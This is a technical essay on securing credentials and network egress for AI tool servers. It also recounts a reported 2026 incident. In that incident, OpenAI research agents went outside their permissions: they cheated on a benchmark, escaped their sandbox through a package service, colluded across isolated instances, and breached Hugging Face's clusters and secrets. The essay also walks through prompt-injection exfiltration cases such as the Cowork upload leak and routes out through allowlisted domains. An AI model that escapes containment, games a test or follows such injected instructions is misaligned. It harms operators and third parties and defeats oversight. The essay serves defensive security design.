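The refund server needs a credential for the payments interface, and the company keeps its credentials in the secrets store. The operator has to deliver that one credential without giving the server access to the others.

Suppose the payments interface now identifies the refund server by a secret key sent with each request, instead of by a certificate, and still requires the employee's ticket. The operator can put the key in the server's settings before the server starts, let the server fetch the key from the secrets store while it runs, or have a proxy outside the server add the key to approved requests.

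### A key in the server's environment

The simplest arrangement uses an environment variable. A deployment program copies the payments key from the store into the refund server's settings, and the server receives the key at startup and attaches it to each request. The server never contacts the store, so the operator can block that connection.

Anything running on the server can read a key stored there. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* says that each hosted Claude Code session copies the configured values into ordinary environment variables, which any command the agent runs can read. Anyone who uses the same environment can read them too. In July 2026, Anthropic told users not to put credentials in these variables, although it had no dedicated secrets store to offer instead. By November, users could save a key as a "network secret" that a proxy attaches to requests.

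A manipulated agent that can only call the refund tool can use the key, because each refund request includes it, but the agent can't read the key. If the server also has a tool that runs commands or displays settings, the agent may be able to read the key too. Someone who has compromised the server can copy the key and use it from anywhere the payments interface accepts connections. The copy works until the operator replaces the key, which usually requires restarting the server because a running program keeps the value it started with.

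Attackers routinely collect these variables. In August 2026, Microsoft described malicious code in more than 400 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript software. The code copied the values of all environment variables and searched the machine for other credentials. It then used the credentials it found to log in to AWS, Kubernetes and HashiCorp Vault, a widely used secrets store, and collected the secrets those accounts could read. The targets were developers' computers and build systems, but the same code would work on a tool server. An operator who uses this arrangement should therefore make sure the environment contains only the payments key, and no login for the secrets store.

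### A key fetched at run time

In the second arrangement, the server starts with an identity instead of a key. On AWS this is usually a role, with temporary credentials from the metadata service. The server presents its identity to the secrets store, which checks whether that identity may read the payments key and, if so, returns the key for the server to use. The operator can replace the key in the store without restarting anything, and the store can log each read.

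The drawback is that the server has an open connection to the store. Someone who compromises the server can copy every secret its identity may read, and can fetch replacement keys until the operator revokes that identity. If the identity can read only the payments key, the damage is not much greater than with an environment variable, but if it can read the whole store, the attacker gets every secret in it. Trend Micro found that Shai-hulud 2.0, malware from November 2025, used stolen cloud credentials in this way to retrieve secrets from AWS, Google and Azure stores.

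Some tool servers exist to manage a secrets store, so the operator can't remove their access to it. HashiCorp's *MCP server best practices* covers one such server, for Vault. It recommends that each user connect with an individual token that has minimal permissions, never a shared or root token, and that operators turn off the tools that create, edit or remove secrets if agents don't need them. Even then, a manipulated agent may be able to request any secret the user's token can read, without running code on the server.

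### A key that stays outside the server

A credential-injecting proxy adds the key after the request has left the server. *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy* (simedw, June 2026) describes a working system that gives each sandbox a placeholder where the real key would go. The placeholder is there mainly because many software libraries crash at startup without a key. Firewall rules let the sandbox connect only to the proxy, which replaces the placeholder with a real key from the secrets store.

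Anthropic uses a similar system, called Agent Proxy, for Claude Tag, an agent that works in Slack channels. According to Anthropic's *How agent identity works*, the proxy attaches a stored credential to a request if the destination matches a rule for that credential. If an administrator has allowed the destination but assigned no credential to it, the proxy sends the request without one. It blocks all other requests. After an administrator saves a credential, the setup screens never display it again.

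The company can't use Agent Proxy for its refunds, because Anthropic's *Network requirements* states that a connected service must accept traffic from the internet. simedw's proxy wouldn't work unchanged either, since it rejects every private address. The company therefore runs its own refund proxy, with an exception for one internal system. Its rule might look like this:

```
caller:      refund-server
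host:        payments.internal
request:     POST /refunds
credential:  payments-refund-key, in the header only
otherwise:   refuse
```

An employee asks the assistant to refund an order. The refund server checks the employee's token and gets a ticket from the login service, as before. The request then takes these steps:

1. The refund server writes a request with the order number, the ticket and a placeholder for the payments key. It sends the request to the refund proxy, which has replaced the payments interface as its one permitted destination for refunds.
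2. The proxy checks a short-lived token that identifies the refund server. In simedw's system, the token also states which customer's agent is running and what that run may do.
3. The proxy compares the host, path and request type with its rule.
4. The proxy looks up the host name itself and confirms that the result is the payments interface's address.
5. The proxy gets the payments key from the store, puts it in place of the placeholder, and sends the request.
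6. The payments interface checks the key, the ticket and the order, makes the refund, and replies through the proxy.

An attacker who makes the refund server reveal its environment gets only a placeholder, and sending it somewhere else doesn't help. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, which covers another of the company's agent services, explains that if the developer has set a list of hosts for a credential, the proxy substitutes the real secret only for those hosts. Any other host receives the placeholder.

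The proxy should also replace the placeholder with the real key only in the request's headers. Anthropic warns that agents often build the body of a request from the content they are working with. If the proxy replaced placeholders there, an attacker could get the agent to post the placeholder in a comment on a permitted website, and the published comment would contain the real key. Anthropic's service allows substitution in both the headers and the body unless the developer chooses one.

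Under all three arrangements, a manipulated agent that can only call the refund tool can request refunds but can't read or keep the key. The arrangements differ much more once someone has compromised the server:

| Arrangement | Can read | Can use | Can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key in the environment | The payments key | The key, from any place the payments interface accepts | The key, until the operator replaces it |
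| Key fetched at run time | Every secret the server's identity may read | Those secrets and the identity | Copies of the secrets, and newer ones until the operator revokes the identity |
| Credential-injecting proxy | A placeholder and a token for the proxy | The payments key, for requests the proxy allows | Nothing that works without the proxy |

### Where injection doesn't work

A proxy can't add a key to a request it can't decrypt. Anthropic describes two solutions. The tool can address its request to the proxy, which then opens its own encrypted connection to the service. Alternatively, the proxy can decrypt all traffic passing through it, using a certificate that the tool server has to trust. The second method needs no changes to the tool, but simedw had to set five certificate variables to cover different programming languages and libraries. If one is missing, the connection fails,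 and an agent may respond by turning off certificate checks. The company controls its refund server's code, so having the server address the proxy directly is probably easier.

Some credentials are never sent in the request. To call AWS, for example, a program uses its secret to calculate a signature and sends only the signature. A program that has only a placeholder for the secret calculates the wrong signature. Other services exchange a long-term secret for a session token, and Anthropic notes that this token comes back to the sandbox in readable form. It advises making the exchange outside the sandbox and storing the token in the vault.

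The service may also repeat the key in its reply, for example in an error message. Permit's *Security* documentation describes how its commercial proxy removes injected secrets from replies. Permit calls this best-effort because the proxy searches only for the exact key and a few common encodings, so it misses a key written in another form.

Agent Proxy carries only HTTP and HTTPS, so it can't carry the ticket server's database connection. Anthropic suggests putting an HTTP interface in front of such a system. If the company doesn't want to build one, the ticket server will have to hold a database password, and the operator should limit the database account to looking up tickets.

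### Secrets stores with public addresses

Many cloud secrets stores have a public address, whereas the earlier count of what the fetch server can reach assumed an internal one. AWS states that programs can call its store, Secrets Manager, "from any network location", although customers can restrict this. Microsoft's *Configure Azure Key Vault firewalls and virtual networks* says that the firewall for Azure's store is off by default. Both stores require callers to authenticate.

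Blocking only private addresses doesn't cut off access to a secrets store that has a public address. The fetch server's egress proxy has to allow the public web, so it would also deliver requests to AWS's store. A manipulated agent could do little with that connection, because a simple fetch tool can't sign a request with the server's role. Someone who had compromised the fetch server and obtained credentials for a role could sign requests and read whatever that role allowed. Anthropic lets Agent Proxy administrators allow all hosts. The proxy then still blocks private addresses and metadata services, but these don't include a secrets store's public address.

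An allowlist can have the same gap if it names a provider's whole domain. The default list for Claude Code's cloud sessions includes every subdomain of amazonaws.com, api.aws and googleapis.com, according to Anthropic's November documentation. The preset list of common dependencies in Kiro, a coding agent, includes amazonaws.com. These entries are convenient because software packages and container images often come from the providers' storage services. But the address of AWS's secrets store for its Northern Virginia region is secretsmanager.us-east-1.amazonaws.com, so allowing every subdomain of amazonaws.com lets the agent contact it. An operator who needs one storage service should allow its exact host name.

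The more reliable remedy is to make the store refuse requests from the wrong network. On AWS, the company would do this in four steps:

1. Create a private endpoint, which gives the store an address inside the company's network.
2. Write network rules that let the refund proxy contact this endpoint and block the tool servers.
3. Replace the endpoint's default policy, which AWS says allows full access to the store, with one that lets the refund proxy's role read the payments key and nothing else.
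4. Attach a policy to the payments key itself that refuses to release it unless the request came through the endpoint.

The last step matters because creating a private endpoint doesn't close the public address. AWS's *Resource-based policies* gives an example of such a policy, which denies requests for a secret's value unless they come through a named endpoint. This would block an attacker who stole the refund proxy's role credentials and used them from home, as the Capital One intruder did with stolen credentials. AWS warns that the policy also blocks AWS services that need the secret but don't connect from the private network, so the operator should check for those first.

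The endpoint's policy works alongside the other permissions and doesn't replace them, according to AWS's *Control access to VPC endpoints using endpoint policies*. If the fetch server's role can read the whole store, the server can still use the public address to read any secret that has no policy of its own. The operator should therefore also remove the role's permission to read the whole store.

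Azure needs an equivalent last step because a vault with a private endpoint still accepts traffic at its public address until the operator sets public network access to "Disabled" (Tenable, *9.3.7 Ensure that Public Network Access when using Private Endpoint is disabled*).

### Eighty-six seconds

In *Breached in 86 seconds*, Sharma and Sedai (2026) used records from Microsoft's managed Kubernetes service to reconstruct a credential theft. A malicious package arrived in a pod that ran an AI model, and 86 seconds later the pod's identity credentials had left the cluster. The attacker didn't need to exploit a known software flaw or escape the container.

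The theft looked like normal activity. AI programs often install packages while they run, so security teams have learned to ignore those events. The code then called Azure's metadata service, as many legitimate programs in such pods do. Sharma and Sedai found that malicious and legitimate calls use the same address and headers. They add that one compromised pod can expose cluster tokens, credentials for the systems that build and deploy software, and the Azure identity.

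The pod ran a model, but a tool server with a cloud identity would have the same weakness. The post doesn't identify the customer or describe what the attacker did with the credentials. The case shows that a credential theft can finish before a person has read the first alert, but it is a single case that the researchers chose, so it doesn't show how fast such thefts usually are.

If the pod had received its keys through an environment variable and had no Azure identity, the attacker would have stolen the keys instead, although these might have given access to fewer systems. Fetching keys at run time would have been worse, because it requires the kind of identity the attacker stole. With those credentials, the attacker could have read every secret the pod was allowed to fetch.

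A credential-injecting proxy would have prevented the theft only if the operator had also removed the pod's Azure identity, blocked the metadata service and turned off the pod's cluster token. The malicious package would then have found placeholders instead of credentials. Default-deny egress would also have blocked any direct connection to the attacker, and possibly the package download, depending on where the package came from.

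Removing the identity would also make detection easier. If a pod has no reason to call the metadata service, any call from it is suspicious. Many operators could start by removing unused identities, since 51% of the workload identities Microsoft observed in production were completely inactive.

### Misuse through the proxy

An attacker who compromises the refund server can't steal the payments key but can still use it by sending refund requests to the proxy, which adds the key to any that match its rule. ZenML acknowledges this problem in a small demonstration of the design. The worker program can read the token that admits it to the proxy, so a manipulated agent could call the proxy directly. The agent would not learn the real credential, but the token doesn't limit which requests the agent can send to a permitted service.

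The attacker loses this access when the operator isolates the server or revokes its token, whereas a stolen key would keep working. The proxy can also limit requests. For example, Anthropic lets administrators restrict a credential to one host, one path or read-only requests. A read-only rule would suit a tool that looks up orders, but not the refund server, which has to make changes. Rate limits help a little, but Permit's default of 600 requests a minute to each host would still allow many false refunds, and its limiter lets every request through if the database that keeps the count is unavailable. The payments interface is a better place to limit the number and size of refunds.

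A proxy can also hide who asked for an action. In Claude Tag, everyone in a Slack channel shares the credentials that apply there, so anyone in the channel can have the agent read or change whatever the connected account can. The company's refund requests avoid this problem because they still carry the employee's ticket.

### Separate proxies and narrower keys

A proxy that adds credentials for every tool server becomes the best target in the network because it can obtain all their keys and, if it decrypts traffic, read everything the servers send. Permit's gateway stores credentials unencrypted by default and only logs a warning.

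Sharing one proxy can create a confused-deputy problem even if nobody breaks into it. If the fetch and refund servers used the same proxy, and it chose credentials by destination alone, an attacker could manipulate an agent into having the fetch server send a request to the payments interface. The proxy would attach the payments key, and the fetch server, which needs no credentials, would then have the refund server's access. The proxy's rules therefore have to name the caller as well as the destination, as the refund rule does.

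simedw's system uses a single proxy process for many sandboxes and distinguishes them by their tokens and network addresses. This saves memory and startup time, but a flaw in the process could expose every customer's keys. A company with three tool servers can afford more separation:

| Server | Outgoing connection | Credential |
|---|---|---|
| Web fetch | Egress proxy with no internal routes and no access to the store | None |
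| Refunds | Refund proxy, which can contact only the payments interface and the store's private endpoint | Payments key, held by the proxy |
| Tickets | Ticket database | Password for a lookup-only account, held by the server |

The refund proxy should run on a different machine from the refund server and have its own identity. Infisical, which makes a secrets manager, sets up its agent proxy this way. The proxy also keeps rechecking each agent's permissions and fails closed, so an operator can withdraw an agent's access without waiting for its session to end.

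Default settings can undo this separation. In Claude Tag, an administrator can apply a credential to a single private channel so that sessions in other channels can't use it. But the first credential added for a service on the main connectors page applies to all of Slack as soon as it is saved. To keep it out of other channels from the start, the administrator has to add it from the private channel's page or in a bundle limited to that channel.

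The payments interface should also limit what the key can do. A key that can create refunds but can't list customers, change settings or issue new keys is much less useful to a thief. If an attacker took over the refund proxy, the payments interface would still refuse any request without a valid ticket from an employee allowed to make the refund.

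## Can data still leave through an approved destination?

A credential-injecting proxy stops an attacker from copying the payments key, but it doesn't protect other data, such as the contents of the company's support tickets. An allowlist stops a tool server from sending that data straight to an attacker's machine. It may not stop the server from sending it to an approved service where the attacker also has an account.

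Critics of domain allowlists argue that data can still leave through an approved domain, because allowing a domain allows everything it can do, which may include storing files for strangers. Some vendors have described an allowlist as a firm boundary. When Vercel, a cloud hosting company, introduced domain rules for its sandboxes, it wrote that compromised code "cannot exfiltrate data" because the firewall blocks every domain that isn't on the list. Vercel has since moved towards the critics' view. Vercel's *Full Sandbox egress firewall now available on Hobby plan* describes the firewall only as a way to "reduce data exfiltration risk", and Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, counts every permitted destination as part of the boundary that needs protecting.

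NVIDIA had the same disagreement with Lasso Security, which sells protection for AI systems. In *Thinking Outside The Box*, Pearl (2026) tested NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running agents in a sandbox. NemoClaw's rules specify which domains an agent may contact and which programs may contact each one. Pearl got data out through GitHub and the chat service Discord without breaking a rule. NVIDIA replied that the attacks were outside the scope of its disclosure program. TechTalks' *Why sandboxing OpenClaw doesn’t stop data exfiltration* (2026) reports that NVIDIA excluded them because the sandbox had behaved as configured. Pearl agrees that it had, but considers that behavior the problem. The tests used an early alpha version, and Pearl had to complete the Discord settings by hand, but the default rules already allowed GitHub.

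### The Claude Cowork leak

Claude Cowork needs Anthropic's API to function, so its allowlist has to include api.anthropic.com. Any Anthropic customer can upload files through the same API, and the key sent with the request determines which account receives them.

Security researcher Johann Rehberger found this path in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed. According to *Claude Pirate*, his account on Embrace The Red, he reported it on 25 October 2025, and Anthropic closed the report within an hour because it considered this a model safety issue. Five days later, Anthropic confirmed that such leaks were in scope and blamed the closure on a mistake in its process.

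The path was still open when Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described a demonstration in which hidden instructions in a document led Cowork to upload a confidential loan estimate to an outsider's Anthropic account, with no human approval required. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, but PromptArmor also got customer records out with Opus 4.5, a model more resistant to prompt injection. In both cases, the egress rule worked as designed, allowing the request because it went to an approved domain. These demonstrations don't show whether anyone used the path against real customers.

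Anthropic fixed the flaw with a second proxy, inside Cowork's virtual machine, that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the session's token, so it rejects uploads that use an outsider's key. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something for the sender. Rehberger had suggested the same principle in October, that the sandbox should communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

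Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program. But the proxy then runs beside the code it restricts, so it has to withstand interference from that code.

Anthropic used to think of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now prefers to think of each entry as a "capability grant" that gives the agent every function available at that domain. By that reasoning, the operator has to ask what a stranger could do with an account on each approved service. The fix covers only Anthropic's interface, and Rehberger warned that other domains on the default list might allow similar leaks. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch*, Cowork's web search and web fetch tools bypass the egress controls, so their traffic doesn't pass through the list.

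### Five levels of rule for one service

Suppose the company adds a fourth tool server, which saves monthly reports to its account at an online storage service. The operator could restrict the connection at any of five levels, each added to the ones before it:

```
address:          allow 203.0.113.0/24, port 443
domain:           allow files.example.com
account:          require the company's own key
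method and path:  allow only POST /company/reports/
content:          refuse files that contain customer records
```

| Rule | What it stops | What it must decrypt | What can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | Connections to other networks | Nothing | The tool, when the service changes its addresses |
| Domain | Most connections to other sites | Nothing | Protocols that don't reveal a host name |
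| Account | Uploads to an outsider's account | The request's headers | Programs that don't trust the proxy's certificate |
| Method and path | Functions the tool doesn't use | The request line | The tool, when the service changes its interface |
| Content | Data that the filter recognizes | The whole message | Legitimate files that resemble forbidden ones |

Address rules work with any protocol, but the one above might also admit unrelated sites that share the storage service's addresses. A domain rule can usually tell these sites apart by the host name, which the client sends unencrypted at the start of a secure connection. Vercel chose this method because an HTTP proxy would have broken database protocols such as Postgres. E2B, another sandbox service, states in *Internet access* that domain rules work only for web traffic on ports 80 and 443, and not for QUIC, a newer web protocol. E2B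 also warns that blocked connections may look successful from inside the sandbox, because its firewall has to accept a connection before it can check the destination. Operators testing these rules should therefore check whether a reply arrives.

The client supplies the host name, so a different site on the same infrastructure may answer a request that names an approved host. This is called domain fronting. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* recommends approving narrow, single-purpose host names. If that isn't enough, the firewall has to decrypt the request and check or replace the host name inside it.

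A rule limiting which account requests can use would have stopped the Cowork leak. Credential injection can enforce this limit, but only if the proxy refuses every request that doesn't match an injection rule. In Vercel's firewall, an injection rule can add the company's key to requests for certain paths, but requests for other paths on the same domain still go through unchanged and could carry an outsider's key. The operator has to end the list with a rule that rejects all remaining requests. Vercel also doesn't apply injection rules to Postgres connections, so a database tool needs another way to restrict the account.

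Method and path rules block functions that the tool doesn't need. Docker's *Organization network access policies* describes a read-only option that permits three request types, including GET. This blocks ordinary uploads, but a GET request can still carry data in its URL. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) notes that user interfaces and logs often shorten URLs or omit the full request, so a reviewer might not notice such a leak.

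Path rules can also control what comes in. *Avalon-M1* gave agents in training access to a public service for Go packages. For some tasks, that service offered later versions of the code the agent was supposed to fix. *Avalon-M1* therefore placed rules denying those packages, and copies of them under other owners, ahead of the rule allowing the service.

Tuttle suggests enforcing content rules by sending requests through a proxy that the operator controls, which can remove sensitive fields. This works best for data in a known format that nobody has tried to hide. In Pearl's GitHub test, an automatic scan recognized a plain access token and GitHub revoked it, but the scan missed a disguised token of the same kind, and the agent recognized the script as malicious only after the data had left. The token gave access to the attacker's account and was not the stolen data, but a filter would have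 the same difficulty recognizing disguised customer records. Content rules are more useful against accidental leaks than against an attacker who can run code and choose how to disguise a file.

For the storage service, the account rule probably helps most, because an attacker's upload would go to the company's own account. The operator also has to block public file sharing from that account.

### Platforms that accept uploads from anyone

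The account rule is less effective on platforms where people publish things for each other. If the company's agent is allowed to use GitHub, an attacker doesn't need to supply a key. The agent can post data in a comment on a public project, where the attacker can read it, and the request still uses an approved destination and the company's own account.

Docker warns that allowing github.com also allows user-generated content, which agents could use to send data out. Developers who use coding agents usually need such sites. Docker's *Local policy* describes a default-deny preset called Balanced whose allowlist already includes code hosts, container registries and cloud services. Docker can also ask a person to approve each destination, but that doesn't stop data from leaving through GitHub once the person has approved it for ordinary work.

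A path rule that covers only the company's own private projects comes closer to a solution, if the platform puts the project's name in the path. Some interfaces, such as those built with GraphQL, use one path for every operation and specify the operation in the message body, so the proxy has to read the body as well.

The operator can instead limit when the platform is available. *Avalon-M1* lets an environment install what it needs under one policy, then switches to a stricter one before the agent's first command. Vercel offers the same kind of change without a restart. The operator should add confidential data only after the switch, because installing a package can run its author's code. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on Kubernetes, gives sandboxes no outside access by default and requires both an inspecting proxy and an approval step for exceptions.

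None of this suits the company's fetch server, which may have to contact a website that an attacker owns. The operator can do more for that server by controlling what the agent has read. An agent that has customer tickets in its context shouldn't be able to use the fetch tool in the same session.

### Name lookups and certificate checks

Some of these rules still let data leave through DNS lookups. In Vercel's firewall, a policy that allows only IP address ranges, even private ones, lets the sandbox look up any domain name. Domain rules restrict lookups, and the strictest setting blocks them all.

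E2B allows a public name server by default but warns that this leaves a gap. It recommends that operators run their own. Operators can also remove name servers altogether, because E2B's firewall can connect to approved domains on the sandbox's behalf.

Certificate checks can create a similar path. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported that researchers at the security startup AIR had found a way to get data out of Vercel Sandbox through an approved server's handling of certificates. As of 13 October, Vercel had no patch and had told AIR it needed time to find one.

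### Stopping leaks and limiting access

Network limits are meant both to keep data from leaving and to keep a tool server away from internal systems. People who take these leaks as proof that the limits don't work are considering only the first purpose. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) observes that operators built most allowlists for the first purpose and now need them for the second as well.

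In the Cowork case, the attacker received files from the folder that the user had shared. The computer's other files and the user's stored credentials stayed outside the virtual machine, and the leak didn't connect the attacker to an administrative endpoint or a secrets store. Similarly, an attacker who manipulates the company's agent may use the fetch server to send out a ticket, but can't use that server to open the build console if the egress proxy has no internal routes.

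A leak through an approved outside service doesn't give the agent access to internal systems as long as the service has no route back into the company's network. An approved internal service is more dangerous because the agent can use it to reach systems it can't reach directly. OpenAI's agents used a package service this way in July to get out of their test environment.

### Measuring leaks under each rule

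Researchers could settle much of the dispute by running the same agents on the same tasks under each of the five levels and with no restriction. They would plant a harmless fake secret in each task, attack the agents, and record how often an outsider obtained the secret. They would also count the tasks the agents completed, since a rule that blocks everything would stop every leak.

Little research exists on this question. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, lists one paper in its category for network egress control. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents under graded security policies, offers a possible starting point. The network rules in its "high" policy allow 205 domains. The addresses where Datadog, a monitoring company, collects logs are among them and are the kind of approved destination that deserves testing.

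*The Framing Gap* (2026) counts a secret sent by a tool as a leak only if it goes to a host other than the trusted one, so the Cowork leak wouldn't count. *Silent Egress* (2026) instead examines network traffic, which can reveal transfers that the agent never mentions in its reply. To detect leaks through approved services, researchers would also need to control an outsider's account on each service and check whether the secret arrives there.

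The attacks also have to adapt to the rules. An attack that always sends data to the attacker's own website would fail completely against a domain rule, so the rule would look more effective than it is. Each level would also need enough runs. If researchers saw no leaks in 300 independent runs, they could be about 95% confident that the true leak rate for those attacks was below 1%.

If adaptive attacks rarely succeeded under domain rules, Vercel's original description would be roughly right for the agents tested. If leaks stayed common until the researchers added account or path rules, that would support Anthropic's view. The number of completed tasks would show how much the added rules interfere with the agents' work.

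## Does the separation hold against a capable, persistent agent?

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 started from a network that was supposed to have no outbound access. They were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but an internal research model trained to be persistent did most of the damage. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat, because the agents expected to find the benchmark's solutions on Hugging Face's servers.

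The main dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through OpenAI's internal package service |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights on the package service |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI takes the service offline after an outage and rebuilds it |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt service |
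| 11–13 July | Agents run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and enter several of its clusters |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator rights on an OpenAI cluster and read 956 secrets from a secrets store |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) describes an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations that spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 700 agents that were meant to be isolated from each other had worked together on goals that none could have achieved alone.

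The agents also kept going after failures that would have discouraged most human intruders. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, Fortune (2026) reports. The benchmark encouraged this persistence because it included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI found that the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to look for a way out of their sandbox.

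A company's office assistant is much less likely to behave like this. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the setup it uses for customers reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. But an outsider who takes over a tool server can run an agent without those safeguards, so the company still has to know whether its network would contain such an agent.

### The way out through the package service

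OpenAI's containers needed software packages, so OpenAI ran a package service, JFrog Artifactory, inside its research network. Containers requested packages from the service, which could fetch them from the internet. OpenAI could then block the containers' own connections to the outside.

No container had a direct route to the internet, but each could contact the package service, which could contact the internet. This transitive path put the whole internet within every container's reach. OpenAI relied on the service's software to fetch only packages, but flaws in that software let agents use it to send other requests.

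On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound rules blocked the connection even though the sandbox had failed. The agent then escaped through the package service, which the rules allowed it to reach.

OpenAI had tried to close this path days earlier, when it rebuilt the service, by blocking the vulnerable functions and restricting the types of request that agents could make. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July. Agents reached a public website just after midnight on 8 July, less than 48 hours after the rebuilt service came online. The repairs fixed particular flaws but left the service connected to the internet, so the agents only had to find another flaw. If OpenAI had downloaded the packages in advance and then cut the service's connection, a new flaw in the service would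 not have been enough to reach the internet.

Many workloads also used the same credential for the service. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026), a security engineer, points out that the service therefore treated separate containers as the same user. A flaw then let agents use this ordinary credential to gain administrator rights and run their own code on the service, which affected everyone who depended on it.

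The shared credential made the June takeover worse, but it did not create the route to the internet. OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads during the rebuild, and agents still reached the internet two days later.

### OpenAI's new network

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked the containers' access to the package service, and it later removed the service from that environment. It also initially blocked all outbound connections. OpenAI was still putting the permanent design in place when it published its report. Under that design, high-risk workloads can't reach the internet directly or through other systems, except through a service that provides cached internet content for specific tasks.

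Two separate layers enforce the limits, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster's infrastructure. If an agent takes over its sandbox, the second layer should still block it. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that workloads can still use, so that none of them is a less protected way around the boundary.

The design also has to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits. On 19 July, agents used stolen credentials to create public load balancers, which accept traffic from the internet and pass it to internal machines. This may have exposed part of OpenAI's research infrastructure to outsiders.

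The cached internet service needs the closest examination because it occupies the same position as the old package service. OpenAI says other research workloads may use the service for live fetching in approved cases, so it can contact the internet. OpenAI also says technical controls deny high-risk workloads this access, but it doesn't describe those controls. If the same program serves both groups, a flaw in it could reopen a path to the internet for high-risk workloads.

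A safer arrangement would use a separate downloader that opens connections to the cache and copies approved content into it. The cache would never open a connection to the downloader or the internet. An agent that took over the cache could still try to attack the downloader through the cache's replies, but it could not use the cache to contact an outside address directly.

OpenAI's monitoring did not make up for the open path. On 27 June, an alert led responders to find agents scanning the research network, but on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop the evaluation. On 19 July, an alert came at 12:03 UTC, agents were reading the secrets store by 14:43, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That may be true, but OpenAI developed that monitoring knowing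 what the agents had done.

### The first worker at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline published on 27 July, describes how the agents broke into a cluster to which they had no network route. They uploaded a dataset, and a worker inside the cluster opened it. The worker was not a tool server, but it had the same weakness, because it ran inside the company's network and acted on input that a stranger had chosen.

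It also had an address check. According to Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026), the check refused every attempt to make the worker fetch the metadata service's address. But the check did not cover file reads from the worker's own disk, and the agents used these to get the worker's environment variables, including production credentials. A second flaw let the agents run code on the worker.

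The agents could contact the cluster control interface, the metadata service and an internal database used for processing datasets from the worker and its machine. The worker's settings included a password for the database, so the worker probably needed that connection. Its need for the other two is less clear, since it was a program for processing datasets.

The metadata service supplied temporary credentials for the machine's role, which had more privileges than the worker's own identity. The cluster control interface accepted these credentials as proof that the agent was the machine. One agent running on GPT-5.6 could use them to read information about its own machine and pod, but the cluster refused it access to stored secrets. Agents using the research model got further because they obtained credentials for a storage component that had permission to start programs anywhere in the cluster.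 No rule stopped those programs from taking control of the machines they ran on.

The agents could then read the cluster's stored secrets. One object held 136 keys, and Hugging Face traced everything that followed to that read. One of the keys belonged to an internal connector that gave access to many clusters. Hugging Face had used the same credential for the connector on each cluster, with full administrator rights. The agents used it to become administrators of two clusters within a second. By OpenAI's count, they had gone from one worker to control of several clusters in under 13 hours.

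Another key let the agents enroll outside machines in Hugging Face's virtual private network (VPN), which connects remote computers to the company's internal network. They did this 181 times, according to Delinea, then got past the network rules protecting the company's source code and downloaded four private repositories. The rules were of little use because the key had placed the agents' machines on the permitted side.

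The damage was still limited. The agents read the internal database but did not change it, and the only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently related to the benchmark. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or published software. The agents also tried to contact the main platform's production database, but two attempts timed out because the database used a private connection and accepted only approved addresses. Delinea, which sells access-management software, counts this as a success for authorization, but it is better evidence for network separation because the agents never reached a login.

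Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists the first repairs: closing the flaws in dataset processing, rebuilding the affected machines, replacing credentials, and setting stricter rules for what may run on its clusters. The company later blocked every pod from reaching the metadata service. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* notes that no such block existed before the incident. Delinea considers the block the most useful single change, and its opinion carries some weight because the block doesn't require any Delinea product.

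### What each control would have stopped

The judgments in the next table are inferences from the published accounts, since nobody has repeated the incident with different controls. "Yes" means the control would probably have blocked the path the agents used, though they might still have found another one.

| Stage | Network separation | Address checks | Narrower identity | Credential custody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
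| OpenAI's containers reach the internet | Yes, if the package service has no internet route | Only until agents find another flaw | No | No |
| Agents become administrators of the package service | No, containers need the service | No | Unlikely, since the flaw upgraded an ordinary credential | Probably, if a proxy holds the credential and allows only package requests |
| Hugging Face's worker reveals its credentials | No, it has to open uploads | No, the credentials are on its own machine | No, but the credentials would open less | Yes |
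| Agents obtain the machine's credentials | Yes, with the metadata service blocked | No, agents already run code | No, but the credentials would open less | No, the machine needs its role |
| Agents take over machines and read cluster secrets | Partly | No | Yes | Partly, if the cluster stores fewer keys |
| A shared credential opens other clusters | Partly | No | Yes, with a limited credential for each cluster | Yes |
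| Outside machines join Hugging Face's network | No, the key lets them in | No | Partly, if the VPN also checks each device | Yes |
| Agents read OpenAI's secrets store | Probably, if the store accepts only approved networks | No | Partly, if each role can read only a few secrets | Probably, if the machine holds no cloud credentials |

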